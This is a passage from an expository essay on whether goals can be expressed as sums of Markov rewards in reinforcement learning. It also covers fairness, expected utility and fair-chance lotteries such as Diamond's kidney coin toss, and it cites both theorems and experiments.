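The investor violates this axiom. The matched lottery gives an even chance of (1, 1) or (4, 4), and the offset lottery gives an even chance of (1, 4) or (4, 1), where the numbers are growth factors. Each lottery has one result that begins with a factor of 1. If we change that 1 to a 4 in both, each lottery becomes an even chance of (4, 1) or (4, 4), so they are equally good. By additivity, the original lotteries must also be equally good, but the investor, who multiplies the factors, prefers the matched one. When additivity holds, every multiplier can be set to 1, and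 utility is the sum of the rewards.

Bowling and colleagues use an axiom that also allows for discounting, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting a step t before two histories A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. They express this without mentioning utilities. If t is an hour's wait, A is a concert, B is a nap and γ(t) is ½, these two lotteries must be equally good:

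- a 2/3 chance of waiting and then hearing the concert, and a 1/3 chance of the nap straight away
- a 2/3 chance of waiting and then having the nap, and a 1/3 chance of the concert straight away.

The first makes the concert twice as likely, but the second avoids the delay. If γ(t) were 1, every chance would be ½, and the agent would be indifferent to which of the two was delayed.

They prove that a ranking satisfies this axiom and the original four if and only if it has a utility function for which

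u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the empty history has a utility of 0. The first three steps then contribute r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ is the same number for every step, this is Samuelson's discounted utility formula. If γ is always 1, it is the plain sum. A step with a γ of 0 ends the task, because nothing afterwards counts. The ranking determines the rewards completely except for their unit. The team has also published a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

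But if γ varies from step to step, the formula is not an additive representation. Suppose one step has a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.1, and another has a reward of 0 and a γ of 1. If nothing follows, the first step is better, by 1 to 0. If the same future, worth 10, follows each step, the second is better, by 10 to 2. The ranking of the two steps depends on the future they share, so it isn't strongly separable. This agent can ignore its past when it chooses, but the value of each step still depends on the others.

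### A goal that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a machine gives one unit to Ann or Bob on Monday and another on Tuesday, and its designer wants them to take turns, in either order. The designer can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms by assigning 1 to the two histories in which they take turns and 0 to the other two, then ranking lotteries over histories by expected value.

Now try to find Markov rewards r(Ann) and r(Bob) for giving a unit to each person, with some positive discount factor γ. Serving Ann and then Bob must be better than serving Ann twice:

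r(Ann) + γr(Bob) > r(Ann) + γr(Ann).

This requires r(Bob) to be higher than r(Ann). But serving Bob and then Ann must also be better than serving Bob twice, which requires r(Ann) to be higher than r(Bob). No rewards can meet both conditions. A different γ for each person wouldn't help, since the same γ appears on both sides of each comparison. Different rewards for each day wouldn't help either, because no sum over days can favour taking turns regardless of who goes first. The designer's goal violates memorylessness, since the best use of Tuesday's unit depends on who had Monday's.

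A Markov reward could make the machine take turns in one order, for instance by giving it 1 for serving Ann on Monday and 1 for serving Bob on Tuesday. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a Markov reward can produce any policy that chooses a definite action in each state, by rewarding the agent whenever it follows the policy. But under the rewards in this example, serving Bob first and then Ann is the worst history, although the designer thinks it is as good as the other order.

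David Abel and colleagues had already found tasks like this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). One has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. If both acceptable policies are optimal, so are the two that repeat an action, just as with Ann and Bob. Another is to keep moving in any one direction on a grid. If always going west and always going north are both optimal, either move is optimal in every square, so a zigzag is optimal too.

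*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states that, for any Markov reward, each state has a set of permitted actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only those actions, in any combination. No Markov reward can therefore make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if all three moves are optimal, playing rock every time is optimal too.

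Abel's team also described a task in which an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues argue that this example fails for another reason. The two policies always produce the same history, so anyone who prefers one of them cares about something other than what happens. Turn-taking is better evidence against a sum over steps, because it is a preference about what happens and it violates temporal γ-indifference.

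### Recording who was served last

We can remove the contradiction if the state includes the name of the person the machine served last. The machine then gets a reward of 1 for serving a different person and 0 for serving the same person again. If the first unit always earns 1, the two histories in which people take turns each total 2, and the other two each total 1. These rewards are Markov because the latest step now includes the name.

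Memorylessness only applies to pasts that lead to the same state. Serving Ann on Monday and serving Bob on Monday used to lead to the same state, but now they lead to different ones. "Bob gets Tuesday's unit" is also now two different steps, one in which Ann got Monday's unit and one in which Bob did. This changes only how the histories are described. The designer ranks the four histories as before, and the two days still interact.

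If we put the entire history into the state, every reward becomes Markov. So whether a goal has a Markov reward depends on what the state includes. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) accordingly defines preferences relative to a chosen "state system".

An agent often needs only a small part of the history to pursue a history-dependent goal. One method uses a simple monitor to track the agent's progress towards a goal such as "collect the key, then open the door". *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that if we add the monitor's state to the environment's state, a policy that is optimal for the combined states is also optimal for the original goal, so the agent doesn't have to remember anything else.

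A machine can equalise Ann's and Bob's totals over two days by remembering only who received the last unit, but this may not be enough over a longer period. If the first three units go to Ann, Ann and Bob, the machine will give the next one to Ann, even though Bob has had less. To equalise the totals, it must record the difference between them, which can keep growing.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough to track how well each person has done if and only if there are finitely many possible results and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can work out the result of any history. Running totals over an unlimited period don't meet the first condition, though in practice a task may end before the memory runs out.

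Even when the memory is finite, the agent has to learn what to do for each of the memory's possible contents. Alamdari and colleagues tested this with a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Five customers come and go, and a doughnut is wasted if the server gives it to an absent customer. After each successful sale, the server's reward is the sum of log(1 + doughnuts received so far) over the customers, which favours an even distribution.

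Because the researchers know how each sale changes the totals, they can create many imagined sales from one real sale by calculating what the reward would have been if earlier sales had gone differently. An agent that also learned from these imagined sales achieved higher welfare than one that had the same memory but learned only from real sales. It also did better than an agent whose neural network had to learn what to remember.

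Learning to allocate fairly is harder in longer tasks because there are more combinations of people's totals to allow for. If ten people can each gain up to one unit per step, and we record their totals to the nearest unit, there are about 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations after 100 steps and about 10⁴⁰ after 10,000 steps. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* reports an experiment in which an agent allocated two items at each step among ten people, two of whom always valued the items highly. With a full record of everyone's totals, the agent learned to allocate items fairly in tasks of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than an agent with no memory.

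The proposed solution is to shrink each person's old total slightly before adding the latest gain. If we multiply it by 0.99 at every step, the total can never exceed 100, however long the task lasts. Agents that discounted the past in this way learned to allocate items fairly even over 10,000 steps. Part of the paper's defence of the method is that people also give less weight to distant events when they judge fairness. But the method makes learning easier by changing the goal. With a factor of 0.99, a past shortfall counts for half as much after 69 steps, so somebody who missed out early on gradually loses their claim to compensation.

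### Welfare before or after averaging

Other researchers keep a separate total reward for each person or objective and combine the totals with a welfare function. *FairDICE* (2025) notes that if the function is a weighted sum, we can apply the weights at every step, which gives an ordinary problem with a single reward. This doesn't work with a function that favours equality, and the result then depends on whether we average over chance before or after applying the function.

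Suppose a traffic controller can let four cars through on each of two roads, or let ten through on one road, chosen at random, and none on the other. We can use the two-person Gini function, with a weight of 3 for the road with fewer cars and 1 for the road with more.

| Policy | Average of the welfare values | Welfare of the average numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Four cars on each road | 16 | 16 |
| Ten cars on one road at random | 10 | 20 |

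In the second row, one road always has ten cars and the other none, so the welfare of each result is 10. But each road has an average of five cars, and the welfare of (5, 5) is 20.

Averaging the welfare values is an ex post evaluation, and it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. We can therefore use the change in welfare at each step as the reward, and make this reward Markov by including the running totals in the state.

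Applying the welfare function to the averages evaluates people's prospects ex ante, and it violates the independence axiom. Giving all ten places to the first road has a welfare of 10, and so does giving them all to the second, but tossing a coin to choose between these options has a welfare of 20. No reward can reproduce this ranking, even if it depends on the entire history. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two policies, its expected total reward is the average of theirs, so it can't be higher than both. Extra memory therefore doesn't solve the problem for this controller, although it does for Ann and Bob.

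*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the second method. It applies the Gini function to expected totals, on the grounds that maximising expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness". *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures fairness with the Gini function.

Fleurbaey's objection to Diamond applies here too, because averaging first favours a policy that is certain to leave one road completely blocked. If the same drivers use the two roads every day for a year, luck will roughly even out, but then we could apply the Gini function to the year's totals, and both methods would favour the random policy. The methods disagree when luck doesn't even out, and then averaging first ensures only that people's chances are fair.

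Attitudes to risk can cause the same difficulty. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. If it dislikes variation in its total enough, it will choose whichever number it didn't get, so that the total is always 1. They observe that a Markov reward can produce this behaviour if the agent remembers the first number.

But it can't reproduce the agent's whole ranking if the agent scores lotteries by, say, their average minus four times their variance. A guaranteed 0 and an even chance of 0 or 0.5 both score 0, but a coin toss between them scores about −0.06. This ranking violates independence too.

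### Where the debate stands

Engineers often want an agent to do as well as possible within a limit. For example, a company might want its delivery robot to earn as much as it can while breaking no more than one item a day on average. Policy A earns $10 a day and breaks one item, while policy B earns $30 and breaks two, so the company prefers A. Suppose a coin flip now decides each morning whether the robot works or stays at home. The daily averages fall to $5 and half a broken item with A, and to $15 and one broken item with B. Both policies are now within the limit, so the company prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals can violate independence, and another to show that they can violate continuity.

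*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines what happens if we give up only continuity. Suppose an engineer thinks no gain in performance justifies even the slightest increase in the chance of a disaster. No single number can represent this ranking, just as no single number can represent leximin on a continuous scale. But a pair of numbers can represent the engineer's ranking, if we compare the first numbers and use the second only to break ties.

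They prove that if such a ranking satisfies temporal γ-indifference with a constant γ, its utility is a discounted sum of rewards, where each reward is a list of numbers. So the two parts of Sutton's hypothesis can fail separately. The utility for the engineer's goal is a sum over steps, but its rewards can't be reduced to single numbers. The goal of taking turns can be represented by a single number, but not one that is a sum of rewards over steps.

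Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying a goal by which rankings of policies each can express. They considered only policies that depend on the current state, and assumed a constant discount factor. Some methods, such as reward machines, can express everything that Markov rewards can and more. A reward machine changes the rewards according to a finite memory, and could handle the case of Ann and Bob.

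Other methods involve trade-offs. Temporal logic can state conditions such as "always avoid the stairs", but it can't rank three histories from best to worst, because each history either meets the condition or doesn't. Average reward over an endless future ignores any difference that lasts only a limited time. Subramani and colleagues found no method that could express nearly everything and was also easy to optimise.

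A utility function can include a sum of rewards that doesn't constrain it. We can choose rewards so that every possible history has a different total, which means the total identifies the history. An arbitrary function of the total can therefore express any function of the whole history, and it alone determines which histories are good.

Researchers still disagree about how much Markov rewards leave out. Subramani and colleagues cite both sides. In 2021, David Silver and others argued that maximising a single reward is enough to drive most intelligent behaviour. Peter Vamplew and others replied in 2022 that safe and general AI needs several rewards. The theorems don't settle the disagreement, because they show which axioms a goal must satisfy but not whether our goals ought to satisfy them.

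*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) recommends that anyone who writes down a Markov reward check what the axioms exclude. The completeness axiom, for example, excludes the view that happiness and justice sometimes cannot be compared. The paper suggests keeping rewards but also considering other ways to describe goals.

In their 2026 paper, Abel and Ho compare rewards to the grammar of a language and preferences to its meaning. Two sets of rewards can mean the same thing, like an active sentence and its passive equivalent, and some meanings may be impossible to express in a given grammar. They attribute the popularity of Markov rewards largely to convenience. When utility has the form r(t) + γu(h), an agent can calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that may come next, without considering every possible history. Abel and Ho leave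 open whether researchers should keep starting from rewards, or start from preferences and then ask how hard each one is to describe and pursue.

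## Diamond's coin toss for an indivisible good

No reward function can make an agent prefer tossing a coin between two policies to following the better of them. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used the same feature of expected utility to object to Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long, so it would be just as good for Ann to get it as for Bob. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin instead of giving the kidney to Ann, because Bob should have a chance too.

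Someone who maximises expected utility can't prefer the coin toss if the only outcomes are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney". These are equally good, so they have the same utility, say 1. The toss then has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving the kidney to Ann, so the hospital may do either.

McCarthy derives this from the independence axiom. If we replace "Bob gets it" on tails with the equally good "Ann gets it", then by independence the new lottery is as good as the original toss. The new lottery gives Ann the kidney whichever way the coin lands.

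This argument doesn't add anything up over people. The hospital's utility function could be the Gini function or the welfare of the worse-off patient, and the toss would still be no better than choosing a patient directly. Diamond is therefore objecting to Harsanyi's assumption that the overall ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Ex ante Pareto doesn't apply here, because compared with giving Ann the kidney, the toss is better for Bob but worse for Ann.

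### The mother who won't toss again

The economist Mark Machina argued in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) that someone who prefers a coin toss to giving the good to either person need not toss again once the coin lands. In his example, retold in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020), a mother has two children, Abby and Ben, and one treat that she can't divide. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abby wins the toss. Ben points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abby the treat, so she ought to toss again. She refuses because Ben has already had his chance.

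The loser could repeat Ben's argument after every toss, so a mother who accepted it would never hand over the treat. The argument assumes that she should base her decision only on what can still happen. Decision theorists call this assumption consequentialism, although moral philosophers use the word differently. The common charge that people who violate independence will abandon their own plans also depends on this assumption. Machina rejects it. The mother wanted a fair procedure, and the risk each child has already run is part of it.

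Bradley and Stefánsson show in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that if the mother tosses again when Abby wins but not when Ben does, the second toss undoes the equality that the first one created. Ben's overall chance becomes ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and Abby's becomes ¼. If she tossed again whoever won, their chances would be equal, just as they are with a single toss. Another possible reason not to toss again is that the treat belongs to Abby once she has won it.

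They also consider a harder case with three children. Suppose the mother can either give the treat to a third child, Carl, or toss a coin between Abby and Ben and give the winner the treat minus a crumb. She may prefer to toss, because this spreads the chances more evenly than giving everything to Carl. But once the coin has landed, she can still choose between giving Carl the whole treat and giving the winner slightly less. If she looks only at what can still happen, she will give it to Carl. If she foresees this, she won't toss.

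Bradley and Stefánsson reply that having a chance may be good for a child, whatever happens afterwards. If so, Abby and Ben both benefit from the toss, and the mother would take that benefit away by ignoring the result. She therefore has a reason to carry out her plan, whether we say that she cares about the past or that the outcome includes the chances each child had.

A mother like this will sometimes avoid free information. If she sees how the coin landed before deciding which child gets the treat on heads, she can't use that toss to be fair. Critics see refusing free information as a sign of irrationality, but this seems unconvincing here, since knowing how the coin landed would not help her find a more deserving child. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues more generally that such objections fail against people who value prospects in their own right, not just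 for the outcomes they may lead to.

### Is a chance worth anything in itself?

Harsanyi denied that the toss has any value in itself. It may still be useful, for example because it prevents a doctor from favouring a friend and may stop Bob's family from suspecting favouritism. But if we could get these benefits in some other way, nothing would be lost by giving the kidney to Ann.

This position is consistent, but it has awkward implications. Suppose that whenever two patients have equal claims to an available kidney, a hospital gives it to the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. If nobody resents the rule or changes their name, Harsanyi must regard it as just as good as a lottery, and as better if running the lottery takes even a minute of somebody's time.

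*In Defence of Pigou–Dalton for Chances* (Stefánsson 2023) defends a weak principle that conflicts with Harsanyi's position. Under this principle, if two people differ only in their chances of survival, it is better to improve the chances of the one more likely to die. Suppose one patient has a 20 per cent chance of living and another has an 80 per cent chance, and we can add ten percentage points to either. The expected number of survivors rises by 0.1 in both cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent. A prioritarian who looks only at how people end up is also indifferent, because each patient will either live or die, and an extra ten points adds the same amount to the expected sum whoever gets them.

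In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal questions whether fairness applies to chances. One test case is an HIV budget that would prevent more harm if we spent it all on preventive measures such as male circumcision, leaving infected patients without hope of treatment. Some people will think these patients have a special claim, and others that we should do the most good we can. But someone who takes the second view could still want a coin toss for the kidney, where being fair doesn't reduce the number of lives saved.

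### Giving up expected utility for the planner

The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed keeping expected utility for each individual but not for the overall ranking. Their social welfare functions are quadratic, and a simple example is the product of the two patients' expected utilities. If the kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼, and giving the kidney to Ann scores 1 × 0 = 0.

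As in Fleurbaey's example of the two regions, the planner may choose an option that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose the delay caused by the toss damages the kidney slightly, reducing its value to 0.9. The toss still scores 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.2, and the planner prefers it to giving Ann an undamaged kidney. Yet whichever way the coin lands, one patient will get a damaged kidney when one of them could have had an undamaged one. The planner's preference therefore violates statewise dominance. Those who value fair chances will reply that this comparison leaves out the chance the toss gave Bob.

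Bradley and Stefánsson have also worked out exactly when a planner who satisfies ex ante Pareto will prefer the toss. Their answer compares two amounts. Suppose, for example, that one person will get $100 and the other nothing. Let c be the certain amount that would be as good for a person as an even chance of the $100. Let e be the amount that, if given to both people, would be as good overall as giving $100 to one of them.

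The toss is as good for each person as having c for certain, so by ex ante Pareto it is as good overall as giving c to both. Giving the good to one person outright is as good overall as giving e to both. So the toss is better exactly when c is greater than e.

| Amount as good for each person as an even chance of $100 (c) | Amount for both that is as good as $100 for one (e) | Better option |
|---|---|---|
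| $50 | $40 | toss |
| $35 | $50 | choose one person |
| $40 | $40 | equally good |

A low c means people are averse to risk, and a low e means the planner is averse to inequality. The planner therefore prefers the toss only if the planner is more averse to inequality than people are to risk. If people's attitudes to risk differ, the toss is better when e is below everybody's c and worse when e is above everybody's c. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, c and e are always equal when everyone has the same attitude to risk, so his planner is indifferent.

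Letting individuals depart from expected utility as well need not justify the toss. On rank-dependent theories, a person values a lottery by starting with the value of its worst outcome and adding the possible improvements, each weighted by a function r of its probability. Suppose the kidney is worth 1 to Ann and to Bob, going without is worth 0, and r(p) = p². An even chance of the kidney is then worth ¼ to each, so the toss has a total value of ½, while giving the kidney to Ann has a total value of 1. A planner who maximises this total will therefore refuse to toss, because the toss exposes two people to a risk they dislike.

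An egalitarian planner might still toss the coin, but only if they cared a great deal about equality. If the planner adds up the square roots of these values, both options score 1. With cube roots, the toss scores higher, at 1.26. Bradley and Stefánsson find it hard to see why a planner should always care more about inequality than the patients care about risk.

Some psychologists and economists think people give extra weight to small probabilities and too little to larger ones. If they are right, a planner who adds up the patients' utilities could favor a lottery among three patients but not between two. Suppose getting the kidney for certain is worth 1 to each patient, an even chance is worth 0.45, and a one-in-three chance is worth 0.35. A lottery among three patients is then worth 3 × 0.35, or 1.05, so the planner will hold it. With two patients, the lottery is worth 0.9, so the planner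 will give the kidney to one of them without a lottery.

### Fairness as part of the outcome

Broome would keep expected utility and describe the outcomes more fully. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the kidney because the hospital picked her", just as getting money honestly differs from stealing it. Suppose the outcome has a utility of 1 if either patient gets the kidney after a fair toss, and 0.9 if either gets it without one. The toss then has an expected utility of 1, which makes it better than choosing a patient, and the hospital can prefer it without violating independence.

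Economists who study games have a similar reason to look beyond material results. Ismail and Peeters (2023), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, cite Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler on a game in which one player divides $100 with another. For the player who divides the money, ending up with $90 may be a different outcome from deciding to keep $90 and give the other player only $10.

But to describe the outcomes more fully, we have to decide what makes a result fair. Suppose two doctors are equally likely to be on duty tonight. One would give the kidney to her friend Ann, and the other would give it to his friend Bob. Each patient has an even chance, but favouritism will decide who gets the kidney. This arrangement is as good as a coin toss if only equal chances matter, but worse if people are owed an impartial procedure.

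There is also a technical difficulty called the domain problem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to every lottery over the outcomes, including one that gives "Ann wins by a fair toss" for certain. But a toss that Ann is certain to win is not fair. The statistician Leonard Savage's version of the theory, which ranks acts instead of lotteries, has the same difficulty. It requires an act that results in "Ann wins by a fair toss" in every state of the world, including states in which nobody tosses a coin.

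We need such lotteries to measure utility. To find the utility of a holiday in Bangkok, we compared it with mixtures of a better and a worse holiday. We can't do this for "Ann wins by a fair toss", because any real procedure that gives this outcome some probability must give "Bob wins by a fair toss" the same probability. Only the average of their utilities can therefore affect a choice, so the hospital would make the same choices whether the utilities were 1 and 1 or 1.5 and 0.5. No choice between real options could confirm that the utilities are equal, though we may assume so because the patients are alike.

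Broome's defenders could ask us to imagine the impossible lotteries and rank them anyway, but it isn't clear what it would mean to imagine Ann winning a fair toss that Bob could not have won. The defenders could instead apply the axioms only to possible lotteries, and accept that rankings of these lotteries don't fix every utility.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory offers another way out. It assigns values to propositions, such as "Ann gets the kidney" or "Ann has an even chance of the kidney", and doesn't need an option that guarantees any outcome we like. Bradley and Stefánsson build on it in their chance-sensitive theory, where the value of a lottery P is

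V(P) = p₁V(z₁ and P) + p₂V(z₂ and P) + …

Here p₁ is the chance of result z₁ under P, and so on. This is still an average weighted by chances, but the value of a result may depend on the lottery that produced it. So getting the kidney by a toss can have a different value from being given it without one.

They suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that going from no chance to an even chance is worth more than going from an even chance to certainty. If an even chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient and the kidney itself is worth 1, the toss is worth 1.2 in total. Even a planner who simply adds up what is good for people, with no dislike of inequality, will then prefer the toss.

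The same assumption explains why many people would rather bet on an event with a known even chance than on the color of a ball drawn from an urn whose contents they don't know, a well-known pattern that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described. Suppose the balls in the urn are either all red or all black, and each possibility seems equally likely. The chance of winning a bet on red is then either 1, which is worth 1, or 0, which is worth 0, so the bet is worth 0.5 on average. A known even chance is worth 0.6. Because this assumption explains something besides fairness, it is less ad hoc than the one about cube roots.

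The theory can also favour biased lotteries. If a chance p is worth √p to Ann but only p to Bob, the total is highest, at 1.25, when Ann has a ¼ chance and Bob has ¾. A fair toss gives about 1.21. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that unequal chances may sometimes be best in theory, though a planner will rarely know enough about people's attitudes to use them. They also admit that the theory may permit too much unless we add constraints, because it lets a person value chances in almost any way.

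### If unfairness harms the loser

Broome also claims that unfairness is bad for the person treated unfairly. If the hospital picks Ann without tossing a coin, Bob is harmed by the unfairness as well as by not getting a kidney. Suppose the unfairness lowers his good by 0.2.

| What happens | Ann's good | Bob's good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wins a fair toss | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob wins a fair toss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
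| The hospital picks Ann | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

A planner who maximises the expected sum now prefers the toss and satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions. This depends on the unfairness being bad for Bob. If it were bad without being bad for anybody, two options could be equally good for each person while one was worse overall, which would violate ex ante Pareto.

Some people will doubt that the unfairness harms Bob if he never finds out about it. Even if it does, counting that harm changes what the sum means, as counting inequality as a harm did. Bob goes without a kidney in both the first and last rows, but his term differs between them, so the sum is not an additive representation in terms of who gets what.

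If a person's good may depend on anything at all, we can write every social ranking as a sum. If W is any function that assigns a value to each outcome for n people, we can define each person's good as W/n, and the n goods add up to W. The Gini function, for example, gives 36 to welfare levels of (4, 4, 4) and 33 to (3, 6, 4). Each person's good is a third of this value, which is 12 in the first case and 11 in the second.

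This construction even satisfies Harsanyi's premises. If W represents the overall ranking of lotteries by its expected value, so does W/n. Everyone's ranking of lotteries is then the same as the overall ranking, so ex ante Pareto must hold. An egalitarian could therefore accept the theorem without changing any judgement about distributions. In this case, we can't infer how to distribute anything from the fact that overall value is a sum of people's good.

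W/n isn't a believable account of how well people's lives go. When the distribution changes from (4, 4, 4) to (3, 6, 4), W/n implies that the person who goes from 4 to 6 is worse off, and exactly as badly off as the person who falls to 3. We could rule it out by requiring that a person's good rises when only their own welfare rises, and that people with more welfare have more good than people with less in the same distribution.

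But these requirements still allow the Gini function to be a sum. Let each person's good be three times their own welfare, minus the gap between their welfare and that of each person who is better off. In (3, 6, 4), the first person's good is 9 − 3 − 1 = 5, the second's is 18, and the third's is 12 − 2 = 10. These add up to 33, the Gini value. In (4, 4, 4) there are no gaps, so each person's good is 12 and the sum is 36. On this account, inequality harms people who have less than others, which many egalitarians already believe.

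The strictest limit would make each person's good depend only on what that person has. The sum would then exclude the Gini ranking, but it would also leave out any harm from unfair treatment. A looser limit would let a person's good depend on whether they had an equal chance, but not on how much other people end up with. This would allow Broome's explanation of the toss and still exclude the Gini ranking of sure distributions.

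So the theorem constrains how we distribute things only if we have some independent idea of what can make a life better or worse. McCarthy thinks that working out what is good for individuals and what is good overall is a single problem. On his view, we can reason in either direction, using the judgements we are surest of to correct the others. That seems sensible, but an egalitarian may be surest that a distribution is unfair, and conclude that the unfairness must be bad for somebody. To argue against this, a utilitarian has to explain why the unfairness doesn't make anyone worse off.

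### Experiments on fair chances

Experiments can test whether people care about chances separately from results. In *Individual sense of fairness*, Karni, Salmon and Sopher (2007) put 135 students into groups of three. One person in each group chose everyone's chances of winning a $15 prize, from a limited range. In one question, the decider could take a 70 per cent chance and leave the others with 5 and 25 per cent, or take 60 per cent and leave them with 35 and 5. Taking 66 per cent left the other two with 17 per cent each.

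If a person cares only about who wins and maximises expected utility, each step along the range changes expected utility by the same amount, so one end is best unless all the points are equally good. But 44 per cent of the deciders' choices fell in a middle band, which in most questions included the point where the other two had equal chances. Another 36 per cent were at or very near the end that gave the decider the best chance. Each decider answered six questions and only the first counted for money, but the researchers found no significant difference between paid and unpaid answers.

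Some of the people who chose the selfish end may still have cared about fairness. The experimenters had assigned the roles at random, so a decider might have thought everyone had already had an equal chance of being in charge. They also asked one of the other two people in each group which allocation was fair, and about a quarter of the answers were also at the decider's selfish end.

Andreoni and colleagues removed self-interest from the choice by having 702 participants divide lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, one of which would receive $10. A computer had already allocated ten of the twenty tickets. If it had given eight to family A and two to family B, a participant could equalise the families' overall chances by giving two of the remaining tickets to A and eight to B. Most participants did something like this.

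Some participants then learned that the winning ticket was among the ten they had allocated, and were unexpectedly allowed to change their allocation. By far the most common pattern was to equalise the overall chances at first and then switch to giving each family five tickets, which happened in 44.3 per cent of cases. Participants equalised the overall chances and kept that allocation, as Machina's mother would have done, in only 17.2 per cent of cases.

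Switching has the same effect as letting Ben have another toss. In the example, family A has an 80 per cent chance if the winning ticket is one of the computer's, and a 50 per cent chance if it is one of the participant's. If the participant always switches in the second case, A's overall chance is 65 per cent.

These participants weren't just choosing at random between options they found equally good. In another version of the experiment, 72 people could increase the prize by giving all their tickets to the family they had favoured less. An expected-utility maximiser who doesn't mind which family wins should accept this for any increase. But participants refused an extra 10 cents in 75 per cent of cases and an extra $5, which would have raised the prize by half, in 47 per cent.

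The researchers also asked whether people who switch regret it. They let 72 participants decide in advance whether to keep the option of changing their allocation. Participants gave up the option in 40.6 per cent of cases, wanted to keep it in 30.2 per cent and didn't mind in the rest. But those who tended to switch were more likely to want to keep it. When other participants had to write a plan beforehand, many equalised the overall chances and gave instructions to split their own tickets evenly if one of them won.

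Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most of these people were following a simple rule of treating the families equally in whatever decision was in front of them. Participants' explanations support this. Some wrote "Same as before" when asked why they had changed their allocation.

### What choices can reveal

These results are strong evidence that many people care about more than which family gets the money. They don't show whether people violate expected utility, because two explanations predict the same choice. A participant who equalises the overall chances may be ranking lotteries over "A wins" and "B wins" in a way that violates independence, or may be maximising expected utility over outcomes such as "A wins after having an equal chance".

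To test expected utility, we have to decide in advance which outcomes count as different. If we distinguish outcomes only by who wins and whether the families had equal chances at the start, someone who values equal chances has no reason to switch, because switching makes the overall chances unequal. If we also distinguish them by whether the participant treated the families equally at each stage, switching makes sense. "Same as before" suggests that the second description is closer to how people thought about their choices, though they may not have noticed what switching does to the overall chances.

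Ismail and Peeters propose learning more by comparing a person's choices in a game with the same choices when nobody else is affected. Suppose that, playing alone, Alice assigns utilities of 5 and 15 to two options. When she plays with Bob, each option gives them unequal expected payoffs, which she dislikes enough to subtract 1 from each utility, leaving 4 and 14. Tossing a coin between the options makes the expected payoffs equal, so nothing is subtracted from the utility of the toss, and it is worth the same to her whether she plays with Bob or alone. If Alice satisfies expected utility when she plays with Bob, the toss must be worth 9, the average of 4 and 14. It must then also be worth 9 when she plays alone, where expected utility would make it worth 10, the average of 5 and 15.

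Alice can value equal chances and still satisfy expected utility when Bob is involved, but only if she dislikes tossing a coin when she is alone and the two attitudes cancel out. Ismail and Peeters prove that if she satisfies expected utility in both settings, the difference Bob makes must also be a probability-weighted average, so she can't have a separate preference for equal expected payoffs. Watching her play with Bob would not be enough to tell whether she has such a preference. The comparison also assumes that, apart from Bob's presence, a $90 payoff is the same outcome for Alice in both settings, which her choices alone can't establish.

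## Redescribing the outcomes in Maurice's and Allais's choices

Which outcomes we count as different determines whether the people who divided lottery tickets between two families violated expected utility. The same difficulty arises in choices that involve neither risk nor fairness. Broome imagines a man called Maurice who prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because cities bore him. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

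Maurice's preferences violate transitivity, so they have no scalar representation. Home would need a higher number than Rome, Rome a higher number than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher number than home. Yet he has a sensible reason for each choice, so it is hard to call him irrational.

We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two outcomes, according to what Maurice turned down. If he stays at home instead of going to Rome, he is merely at home. If he stays at home instead of going mountaineering, he is at home and a coward. Now assign 3 to home without cowardice, 2 to Rome, 1 to mountaineering and 0 to home with cowardice. These numbers fit all three choices. (A similar split let a Markov reward express turn-taking, once the state recorded whom the machine had served last.)

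### How splitting makes transitivity empty

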